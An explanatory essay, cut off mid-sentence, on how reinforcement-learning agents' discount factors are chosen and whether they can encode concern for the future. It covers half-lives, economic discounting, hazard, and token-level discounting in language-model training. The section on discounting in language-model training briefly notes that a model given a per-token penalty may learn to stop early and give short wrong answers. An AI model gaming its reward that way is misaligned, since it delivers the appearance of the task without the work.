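# Choosing a discount rate for an AI agent: can it be inferred from how much the agent should care about the future?

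## What a discount rate is and how it sets an agent's horizon

A discount rate is a number that sets how fast an outcome loses weight in a decision as it moves further into the future. Economists use discount rates to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. An AI agent that makes a long series of decisions also needs some rule for trading a gain now against a gain later. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical score, that rule is nearly always a discount. The higher the discount rate, the less an agent will give up today for something better next month.

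Designers rarely calculate an agent's discount rate from how much the agent should care about the future, though they would like to. Economists treat the discount as a fact about a person's preferences, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune, trying several values and keeping the one that works. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) offer a method whose main attraction is that it makes this manual tuning unnecessary. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, concludes that the designer must fix the rate in advance, and adds in brackets "but how?" In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he calls the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in his model of an ideal agent. Whether a judgment about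 how much the future should matter can remove that arbitrariness is still an open question.

### The discounted return

In the usual model, an agent and an environment interact in steps. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot observes its state (battery high or low) and picks an action (search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge). One step later it receives a single number as a reward, such as +1 for each can or −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. If the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

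Searching on a low battery may bring in a can now and a rescue later, so the robot needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The sum it tries to maximize is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When outcomes are random, the agent maximizes its expected return.

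Suppose an agent can have 10 points at once or 100 points after a delay, with nothing else at stake.

| γ | Value now of 100 points, 50 steps late | Choice | Value now of 100 points, 500 steps late | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 at once | 0 | 10 at once |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 at once | practically 0 | 10 at once |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | wait for 100 | 0.7 | 10 at once |
| 1 | 100 | wait for 100 | 100 | wait for 100 |

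Suppose an agent must choose between a reward at the next step and one ten times larger 50 steps later. If its discount rate γ is 0, it considers only the next reward and takes the smaller one. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". With γ above about 0.955, the agent prefers the larger reward, and at γ = 1 it would wait fifty million steps for it. Even a small change in γ can matter a lot here, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the present value of the later reward by more than a hundred.

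Raising γ can switch an agent's choice and then switch it back. Samiei and colleagues give a small example in which the left path gives an immediate reward of 10, while the right path gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. An agent in between goes right because it gives the 50 enough weight but discounts the later loss more. A very patient agent goes left because it counts that loss almost in full.

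A γ below 1 became the standard choice in large part because it is mathematically convenient. If rewards are bounded, the infinite sum of discounted rewards stays finite. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and Rawat both explain that the classical solution methods then converge on a single answer, because each round of updates reduces the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. This convergence is no longer guaranteed at γ = 1, and researchers who want no discounting in an endless task usually maximize average reward per step instead.

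### Half-life, effective horizon and the length of a step

A value such as 0.99 means little to most people, and two conversions make it easier to judge. The half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half as much as it would now. Setting γᵗ = 1/2 and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps,

which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) recommends the half-life as an interpretable way to choose a discount factor, though there the factor governs how long an agent remembers past rewards.

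An agent's effective horizon is the sum of its discount weights. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is G = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and everything after the first term equals γG. So G = 1 + γG, which gives G = 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, G is 100, so the agent values the endless stream of rewards as much as an agent without discounting would value 100 steps of it.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count: with γ = 0.99, roughly 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) therefore says that the agent neglects rewards *far* beyond the effective horizon. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ it equals ln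 ε / ln γ, rounded up, so an agent with γ = 0.99 needs 459 steps to cover 99% of the weight. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life (before rounding), which is how Hutter defines a horizon. Hutter's rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no more than 10 to 20 steps ahead is consistent with both the agent's half-life of 13.5 steps and its effective horizon of 20.

All of these are counts of steps, and a step can last any length of time. To get a rate per second or per year, let Δ be the length of a step and ρ (rho) the discount rate:

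γ = exp(−ρΔ), or equivalently ρ = ln(1/γ) / Δ.

The half-life in real time is then ln 2 / ρ.

| γ | Half-life in steps | Effective horizon in steps | Half-life, one-second steps | Half-life, one-day steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 6.6 seconds | about a week |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 69 seconds | over two months |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 11.5 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10,000 | 1.9 hours | 19 years |

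How much concern for the future γ = 0.99 expresses depends on the length of a step. With one-second steps, it gives a reward an hour away a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A rate of 1% a year, which is ordinary in economics, halves a reward's weight every 69 years. To match that rate, an agent that acts once a second would need γ ≈ 1 − 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which rounds to exactly 1 in the single-precision arithmetic that many learning programs use. A designer who halves the step length has to replace γ with its square root to keep the same rate, so 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

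OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, illustrates the conversion. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasted about 0.13 seconds. OpenAI (2018) raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it reported as half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes. For comparison, it put the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the system's training algorithm, at half a second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher value, γ = 1 − 1/6300, or an effective horizon of 14 minutes. The aim was to favor winning the game and destroying towers over quick gains such as kills.

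A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps. At the first step, a reward at the end of the game has a weight of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ if γ = 0.998, 0.002 if γ = 0.9997, and 0.04 if γ = 1 − 1/6300. The lowest and highest of these settings differ by less than 0.002, but the weights they give that reward differ by sixteen orders of magnitude.

Converting γ to ρ assumes that all steps take equal time, but Sutton and Barto point out that a step can be any successive stage of decision-making. If an agent sometimes decides after a second and sometimes after a day, a constant γ discounts by the number of decisions, and no single ρ corresponds to it. A designer who cares about days or years must then compute the discount from elapsed time.

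Another assumption in the formula is that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Alternatives include hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that researchers mostly use the constant factor because it is simple.

### Two opposite meanings of "a discount rate of zero"

The discount rate ρ falls as the discount factor γ rises, and it reaches 0 when γ is 1, at which point the agent gives the future full weight. As γ falls to 0, ρ grows without limit and the agent's weight on the future shrinks to zero.

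To an economist, then, a discount rate of zero means full concern for the future, so a benefit in a thousand years counts as much as the same benefit today. But Sutton and Barto's textbook calls γ itself the "discount rate", and writers who follow that usage mean the opposite. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on whether short-sighted agents might be safer, describes agents "with a time discount rate of zero", meaning agents with γ = 0 that would never trade reward now for reward later. An economist and an alignment researcher could therefore both recommend a zero discount rate for the same machine, with the economist meaning γ = 1 and the researcher meaning γ = 0.

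### Deadlines and episodes

A discount gradually reduces the weight of rewards the further away they are, whereas a deadline gives every reward full weight up to some step and none after it. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 and a deadline at step 100 both produce weights that add up to 100. The discount gives a reward at step 90 a weight of about 0.41 and a reward at step 110 a weight of about 0.33, while the deadline gives them weights of 1 and 0.

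The two agents also behave differently. Hutter describes a task in which the agent gets no reward until it first switches from one action to another, when it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k for switching at step k. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent with the deadline waits until step 100, since waiting doesn't reduce the weight it gives the reward. The agent with γ = 0.99 switches at step 10 or 11, which tie exactly, because after that the loss in weight from another step of delay outweighs the gain in reward.

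A moving deadline is worse. Chess programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Hutter notes that an agent built this way can keep changing its mind. In the switching task, it plans at every step to switch at the end of its window, but the window keeps moving forward, so it never switches. A constant discount factor avoids this problem because the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as both draw nearer, so the plan that looked best earlier still looks best when the time comes.

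An episode is one bounded run of training, such as a single game, after which the score is final and the environment restarts. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a final state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. The agent's weights don't change at that point, but no more reward is available, so designers can use γ = 1 in tasks whose episodes always end.

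The difference between a deadline and an episode matters when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. In a classic exercise, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole falls, so the whole task is to delay the end. An agent with a deadline at step 100, however, has no reason to care whether the pole falls at step 101.

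Without a discount, an agent may also have no reason to hurry. Sutton and Barto ask readers what goes wrong when a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Every escape scores the same, whether it takes 20 steps or 20,000. With γ = 0.99, an escape in 20 steps would score 0.83 and an escape in 200 steps 0.14. A designer could make the robot hurry just as well by subtracting a point for every step it spends in the maze, so a γ below 1 need not mean that anyone thinks later escapes matter less.

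In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the best discount factor, γ, differed between tasks even though the researchers' score weighted early and late rewards equally. They trained simple agents on small grid worlds and judged them mainly by undiscounted total reward per episode. When the task was to gather 40 scattered items, the agents did best with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps. Another task offered eight small rewards and a 36-point jackpot that vanished after 2,116 steps, in an episode of at most 6,250 steps. The best horizon there was 128 steps, far shorter than either limit. These are toy problems, with five runs per setting. But the best γ depended on where the rewards lay and how the agents learned, so it would have been a mistake to infer the researchers' concern for the future from it.

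## Why agents discount: concern for the future and other reasons

One reason to give a later reward less weight is that the agent should care less about later outcomes, but there are others. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) lists three: discounting allows for uncertainty about the future, saves computation on long-range predictions and keeps learning stable. Economists would add that people may be richer later and that resources can earn a return in the meantime.

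A choice between two identical benefits, one today and one in ten years, can separate an agent's concern for the future from its other reasons for discounting if both benefits are certain to arrive, both go to people who are equally well off, and waiting brings no gain or loss. An agent that still prefers the earlier benefit has a pure time preference, because none of the other reasons applies.

| Reason to discount | What it depends on | Is it about how much the agent should care? |
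|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Delay alone | Yes |
| Hazard | The chance that the reward never arrives or nobody is left to receive it | No |
| Wealth effect | How much richer the recipients will be | No |
| Opportunity cost | What the resources could earn in the meantime | No |
| Prediction error | How quickly the agent's forecasts get worse | No |
| Stable learning | The training data and the algorithm | No |

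### The Ramsey formula

Economists have long practice in taking a discount rate apart. Their usual tool grew out of Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a society should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which the weight given to an extra pound of spending falls, and δ is pure time preference. The growth rate of spending per person is g, and η measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a person with twice as much to spend benefits half as much from an extra pound. With growth of 2% a year, spending doubles in 35 years, so an extra pound then does half as much good as one now, which amounts to a discount of 2% a year. Economists call the product ηg the wealth effect.

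The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers the appraisal of public projects, uses this formula with an extra term L for catastrophic risk. It sets δ at 0.5%, L at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2%:

r = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

At 3.5% a year, a benefit of £100 in 30 years counts as £36 today. If pure time preference were the only reason to discount, it would count as £86, and a benefit's value would halve with every 139 years of delay instead of every 20. So a designer who gave an agent the 3.5% rate to match how much the British government cares about the future would make the agent seven times as impatient as the government's own figure for δ implies.

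Whether an agent's discount should include the wealth effect depends on what its reward measures. According to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, health benefits have their own rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the wealth effect isn't relevant to them. The same argument applies to an agent whose reward already measures well-being. If the reward is in pounds, the designer can either discount for growth or convert the pounds into well-being. If people are getting poorer, g is negative, so an agent with no pure time preference should give later pounds more weight than earlier ones.

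Some economists see an ethical judgment in η. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, recount an exchange in which William Nordhaus described it as aversion to inequality between generations. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor replied that anyone who held this view with η = 3 should also favor enormous transfers today. An extra pound would be worth 5³ = 125 times as much to a person with a fifth of the resources, so a transfer from the richer person would be worthwhile even if 99% of it were lost along the way. But even on Nordhaus's reading, η weights people only by how rich they are, so a rich person today gets no more weight than an equally rich person in 2100.

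That leaves δ as the only term that reflects concern for the future, provided it includes nothing else. But a rate labeled "pure time preference" may include no time preference. In Stern's review of the economics of climate change, δ is 0.1% a year, and Beard and Kaczmarek point out that all of it is an allowance for human extinction.

### Opportunity cost

Governments can also discount at the return that money would earn elsewhere. CETEx, a research center at the London School of Economics, calls this the "social opportunity cost" approach and recommends that the UK keep using the Ramsey approach instead. If a fund reliably pays 5% a year, someone who cares equally about this year and next should still turn down a project that costs £100 now and returns £103 next year, because the fund would return £105.

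An agent that has the fund among its options needs no discount to choose correctly, since it can compare £105 with £103. Lowering its γ to account for the fund would make its choices worse. With γ = 0.95 per year, the agent values £105 next year at £99.75, so it would rather spend the £100 today than invest it.

### Hazard

Suppose an agent may break down or lose its task at any moment, at a constant hazard rate λ that it knows. Its chance of still running after t steps is e^(−λt), so a reward it can collect only if it is still running is worth that fraction of its face value. If we write γ = e^(−λ), the fraction becomes γᵗ, which is ordinary discounting.

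*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* shows that every policy has exactly the same value in a safe environment with discount factor γ as in an environment with no discounting and a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 might therefore care fully about later rewards but face a 1% risk of dying at each step, or it might face no risk and care less about later rewards, and its choices would be the same in both cases.

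The weights change shape if the agent doesn't know the hazard. Sozou worked this out in 1998. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. The weight on a reward at delay t is then the survival chance averaged over all possible hazards:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. This is hyperbolic discounting. The curve flattens because survival is evidence of safety: an agent that expected a hazard of 5% per step and has survived 100 steps should now expect about 0.8%.

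| Delay in steps | Weight if the hazard is known to be 0.05 | Weight if the hazard is uncertain, with mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* tested this in a toy world where the agent picks one of several paths. Path i pays i points but takes i² steps, and each run has a hidden hazard drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 0.05. Hyperbolic agents estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a constant γ. With γ = 0.975 an agent could pick the right path, but it misjudged the paths' values, so it could choose wrongly if the best path were closed.

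Hazard is the only reason on the list that might let a designer set γ by measurement. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) proposes estimating an environment's hazard rate with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, and then choosing the matching γ. That γ would reflect how dangerous the environment is, not how much the agent should care about the future.

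Setting γ this way also assumes that the danger is the same whatever the agent does. Beard and Kaczmarek accept discounting only for background risk, which doesn't depend on the choice at hand, and this restriction matters for agents too. Suppose a robot can take a short route past a staircase or a longer, safer one. If its designer allows for falls only by lowering γ, the robot applies the same γ to both routes and has no reason to avoid the stairs.

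### Counting the same risk twice

Many training environments already include the chance of an early end. Suppose a simulator ends the run with probability p = 0.01 at every step, because the robot has broken down. The agent loses all later rewards when that happens, so its expected return already reflects the risk. A designer who also sets γ = 0.99 "because the robot might break down" has counted the risk twice, and the weight on a reward t steps away becomes

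(1 − p)ᵗ · γᵗ = 0.99²ᵗ.

Counting the risk of breakdown twice cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50, which can change decisions. For example, an agent may have to choose between 10 points now and 20 points after 50 steps. It should wait, because the later reward is worth 20 × 0.605 = 12.1 points after allowing for breakdowns. If the risk is counted twice, the later reward appears to be worth 7.3 points, and the agent takes the 10.

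If the simulator is safer than the world in which the agent will work, lowering γ once is a sensible correction. If a designer's concern for the future alone would justify a factor of c per step, and the agent breaks down with probability p at each step, γ should be c when the simulator includes the breakdowns and c(1 − p) when it doesn't.

### Should these reasons be in the discount at all?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that even extinction risk should be counted directly in the expected harms and benefits of an action, and that it is no reason for a discount rate. Participants in online discussions about machine intelligence have made a similar but broader argument. How much an agent should discount for practical reasons depends on its chance of surviving and on how well it can predict and influence the future. These factors change as the agent learns or moves to a new environment.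 If the designer fixes them in the agent's values, rather than leaving them to beliefs that the agent can update, it will keep discounting for dangers that have passed.

Prediction error is a possible reason to discount that is separate from concern for the future. But an agent that has no idea which of two actions will work out better in a year should expect the same from both, so that year drops out of the comparison without any discount. Forecasts also don't get worse at a constant rate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that estimate how fast their model's errors build up around each state and plan further ahead where the model is accurate, whereas a single γ would give them the same horizon everywhere. These agents learned more efficiently than the ones they were compared with.

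Beard and Kaczmarek reply to Parfit that, for background risk, the dispute is mostly about words, since discounting for extinction gives the same answer as calculating expected value. They also see an advantage in using a discount rate, because one extinction ends everything after it and a compounding rate reflects how that risk accumulates.

The better reply to the broader argument is that many agents can't work out their own hazards or the limits of their forecasts, and a lower γ is an easy substitute. That is a good reason to use one, but a γ chosen this way doesn't measure the agent's concern for the future. The broader argument also doesn't show that an agent should have no pure time preference. It only removes the practical reasons for discounting, and a designer could still want the agent to value later outcomes less simply because they are later.

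### Why a lower γ can lead to better decisions

An agent can do better by its designer's long-term standard if it plans with a shorter horizon than that standard implies. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this with two discount factors. The evaluation factor γₑ is part of the goal and is used to measure how well the agent has done. The agent plans with the guidance factor γ.

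If the agent had a perfect model of its environment, it would do best with γ = γₑ. But it usually has to estimate the model from limited data. For example, it may have tried an action five times and, by luck, reached somewhere valuable once. A far-sighted plan may rely on many such estimates in a row, so it is more likely to overfit, that is, to exploit flukes in the data.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a larger γ never reduces the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. At γ = 0 there is only one candidate (barring ties), which is to take the highest immediate reward in each state. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises to at least 256 as γ approaches 1. More candidates mean more chances to pick one that only looks good in the data. If the agent has seen each action n times in each state, its loss compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most

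R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + C / [(1 − γ)²√n]

where R is the largest possible reward and C grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of being too short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the cost of trusting a poor model, which rises with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The bound is therefore usually lowest at some γ below γₑ, and that point moves up as n grows.

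Their experiments showed the same pattern. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states each, fixed γₑ at 0.99, and gave agents between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behavior to learn from. With few recordings, agents that planned with a lower γ often did better when judged at 0.99, and the best γ rose as the number of recordings increased. The goal was the same throughout, so the change in the best γ was due only to the amount of data.

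In temporal-difference learning, a common learning method, an agent updates each estimate of future reward using its estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ in this method has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large estimates, once the designer rescales the rewards and the learning rate to match. The penalty is (γₑ − γ)/2γ times the squared estimate, so lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is the same as adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate.

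In their small grid worlds, the lower γ helped most when data were scarce, evenly spread over the states and slow to cover the environment. A standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit without lowering γ. That would be hard to explain if the lower γ had represented how much the future matters.

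*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a similar effect for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. A lower γ acts as built-in pessimism, which these agents need more of when the dataset is small or patchy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that larger discount factors helped its agents plan over long tasks but made their learning less stable.

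A γ found by tuning is no evidence of what the designer cares about, just as it wasn't in Samiei and colleagues' grid worlds. Two designers with identical goals would choose different values of γ if one had more data or a better algorithm.

Jiang and colleagues' distinction also helps to explain why economists and reinforcement learning researchers misunderstand each other about discounting. Rawat recounts that in 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount factor from the assumptions that a person's preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and that the person prefers to have a reward sooner. Koopmans's factor is like γₑ, whereas the one that reinforcement learning researchers tune is usually the guidance factor, and they often report no separate γₑ. Rawat notes an exception, a 2019 paper in which Silviu Pitis derives discounting in reinforcement learning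 from axioms of rational choice.

### Discounting in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a step is usually one token (a word or part of a word) and an episode is one response. Developers commonly set γ = 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They can do this because every response has a maximum length. The model often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns 1 whatever its length, whereas with γ = 0.999 it would earn about 0.9 after 100 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000.

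This γ = 1 doesn't express full concern for the future, because nothing that happens after the response ends can affect the score.

A few groups have tried using a γ below 1 to keep responses short, an approach Yang and colleagues describe as largely unexplored. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. They used binary search to look for the smallest γ that didn't reduce accuracy in training.

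| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school math | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder math (MATH) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 22% to 33% shorter, with little change in accuracy. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on grade-school math fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

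The method relies on a Blackwell threshold, a discount factor above which further increases no longer change which policy is best. Suppose a model can answer in 100 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or in 500 tokens and be right 95% of the time. The longer answer is better if the discount factor γ is above about 0.99986. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the best policy is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, takes the fewest steps to a correct answer. Below the threshold, the model may give up accuracy to save tokens.

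For γ close to 1, γᴷ is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)K, so discounting acts like a penalty of about 1 − γ for each of the K reasoning tokens in a correct answer. Developers could use an explicit penalty per token instead, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then learn to stop early instead of solving the problem. With an explicit penalty, a wrong answer scores better if it is short, whereas with discounting it earns zero at any length. The same paper notes that discounting has the drawback of weakening the influence of distant rewards.

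In tasks with several rounds of interaction, the step over which rewards are discounted can be a whole turn. *GEM* (2025) describes a small model that learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a lower discount factor γ, it used fewer turns, close to the 5.6 that the researchers give as optimal for repeatedly halving the range. Other developers get the same effect by tuning the maximum number of turns.

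A model can have several discount factors at once, in which case no single factor can be the model's degree of concern for the future. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with one factor for its penalty on repetition and another for its reward for correct answers. A low factor worked best for repetition, because it tied the penalty to the tokens that had caused it. A high factor worked better for correctness, because with a lower one the model abandoned lines of reasoning that didn't quickly lead to a reward.

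*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with a range of discount factors (γ) and linking each to an instruction. "Work as quickly as possible" would be paired with a low γ, and "Take as much time as needed" with a high one. γ would then measure how much of a hurry the user is in.

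## Calculating a rate from a designer's judgments about time

The most direct way to get a discount factor is to ask the designer for a trade. Suppose the designer says that x now is exactly as good as y after a delay of t. The agent values the later reward at γᵗy, so it agrees with the designer only if x = γᵗy. Solving for γ gives

γ = (x/y)^(1/t), or, as a rate, ρ = ln(y/x) / t.

If the designer judges $100 now to be as good as $110 in a year, and the agent's reward is counted in dollars, then γ = 100/110, or about 0.909 per year, and ρ is about 9.5% a year. For an agent that acts once a day, γ per step is the 365th root of 0.909, or about 0.99974. Unless the designer has set aside the other reasons for discounting, the answer will reflect those reasons as well as concern for the future.

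Small differences between answers can greatly change the result. For a one-year question, the effective horizon is y/(y − x) years. With x at $100, an answer of $110 gives 11 years, $102 gives 51 years and $101 gives 101 years, so a designer who hesitates between $101 and $102 is undecided between horizons of about fifty and a hundred years. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes this sensitivity and suggests that long-run totals may be easier to elicit than discount factors. A designer could ask, for example, what sum now is worth as much as $1 a year forever, starting today. An answer of N dollars gives γ = 1 − 1/N, and moving from $50 to $51 changes the effective horizon by only one year.

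### Answers for different delays

Suppose the same designer adds that $100 now is as good as $150 in ten years. The formula then gives γ = (100/150)^(1/10), or about 0.960. No single γ fits both answers. With 0.909, it would take $259 in ten years to match $100 now, and with 0.960 it would take only $104 in one year.

If the designer judges $110 in one year and $150 in ten years to be worth $100 now, the two amounts are worth the same as each other, so the average discount factor over the nine years between them is 0.966 per year. The designer is discounting the first year by 9.1% and later years by an average of about 3.4% each.

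Many people give answers with this pattern, and hyperbolic discounting is one attempt to describe it, using a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1, it fits the designer's first answer and predicts $200 for the second, which is closer than $259 but still wrong. A "quasi-hyperbolic" curve applies one extra reduction for any delay, then discounts at a constant rate. With weights of 0.941 × 0.966ᵗ, it fits both answers, though a curve with two free numbers can always fit two answers.

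An agent with such a curve may make a plan and later abandon it. Suppose it will have to choose in five years between $100 at once and $107 a year later. Today, it discounts the later payment by only 3.4% for the extra year, so it prefers the $107 and plans to wait. After five years, the extra year is the first year from the present, so the discount is 9.1%. The $107 is now worth $97.30 to the agent, and it takes the $100 even though it has learned nothing new.

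In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists call this a preference reversal. A hyperbolic discount curve with k = 0.2 per day reproduces both choices.

| When the agent compares them | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
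| 30 days before | 14.3 | 15.3 | wait for $110 |
| 5 days before | 50 | 50 | tie |
| On the day | 100 | 91.7 | take $100 |

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that only a constant rate rules out such reversals, provided that the weight on a reward depends on how far away it is. Let D(t) be the weight at delay t. When an agent compares two rewards one step apart, discounting affects its choice only through the ratio D(t+1)/D(t). The delay t shrinks as the rewards approach, so the agent sticks to its plan in every such choice only if the ratio is the same for every t. If that ratio is γ, then D(t) = γᵗ.

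Strotz also asked what people can do if their own discounting isn't like this. They can bind themselves in advance, or they can choose the best plan that they will actually carry out. The second approach treats the agent's later selves as other players in a game, each with its own preferences. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, meaning a plan that no later self has reason to break, given what the others do. A game may have several equilibria. There are two in a version of the switching task described earlier, where an agent with a moving two-step window puts off its reward forever. In one, the agent receives 1/2 immediately, and in the other it receives 2/3 a step later.

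Equilibria can also be very hard to compute. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study an agent that plans with a constant discount factor at any given moment, but whose factor changes over time. With a factor of 0.95, the agent plans to wait for 110 points at step 4 instead of taking 100 at step 3. One step later, its factor has dropped to 0.75 and it prefers the 100. Even deciding whether a given first move belongs to an equilibrium can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas an agent with a constant γ can find its best policy in polynomial time.

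A designer might do better to discard one of the answers. Strotz thought people judged reasonably well how to divide things between two future dates, as long as neither was close. On that view, the designer should keep the 0.966 that links year one to year ten and ignore the steep discounting in the first year. Strotz offered his view as a practical suggestion about people's own savings and didn't claim to have proved it.

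Tiny inconsistencies, such as those caused by rounding γ, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, by its original standard, is limited by how much its discount weights change from one step to the next.

### The scale of the reward

So far the reward has been in dollars. Suppose instead that the designer thinks $400 does only twice as much good as $100, and so sets the reward to the square root of the amount. The designer still regards $100 now and $110 in a year as equally good, but γ is now √100/√110, which raises it from 0.909 to about 0.953.

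The result also depends on what the recipients already have. If they have $1,000 in either year, the value of the gift is √1,100 − √1,000 now and √1,110 − √1,000 next year, and γ falls back to 0.911.

| Reward function | γ if $100 now = $110 in 1 year | γ if $100 now = $150 in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.909 | 0.960 |
| Square root, recipients start with nothing | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Square root, recipients start with $1,000 | 0.911 | 0.961 |

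If recipients start with nothing and the reward is the amount raised to the power a, the discount rate ρ is a times what it would be if the reward equaled the amount. The designer's first answer is therefore compatible with a rate of 9.5%, 4.8% or 1% a year, depending on whether a is 1, 0.5 or about 0.1. Strotz warns in a footnote that the rate at which a person will exchange consumption now for consumption later depends on both the discount and how much an extra unit is worth at each date.

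A trade between amounts gives a discount rate only once the designer has fixed the reward function, so the rate and the reward function must be justified together. Using a rate inferred under one reward function with a different one causes errors. For example, an agent with γ = 0.953 and a reward in dollars would value $110 next year at $104.90, and would wait for it even though its designer was indifferent.

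Further questions, about gambles, can suggest which scale the designer is using. A designer who thinks $25 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 seems to be using the square root, since √25 is half of √100. But Strotz cautions that a scale derived from gambles may not be the one that applies to trade-offs over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, assume that one scale does serve for both, and their work suggests a question that yields γ directly. Take two possible futures, A and B, where A is better, and compare two gambles:

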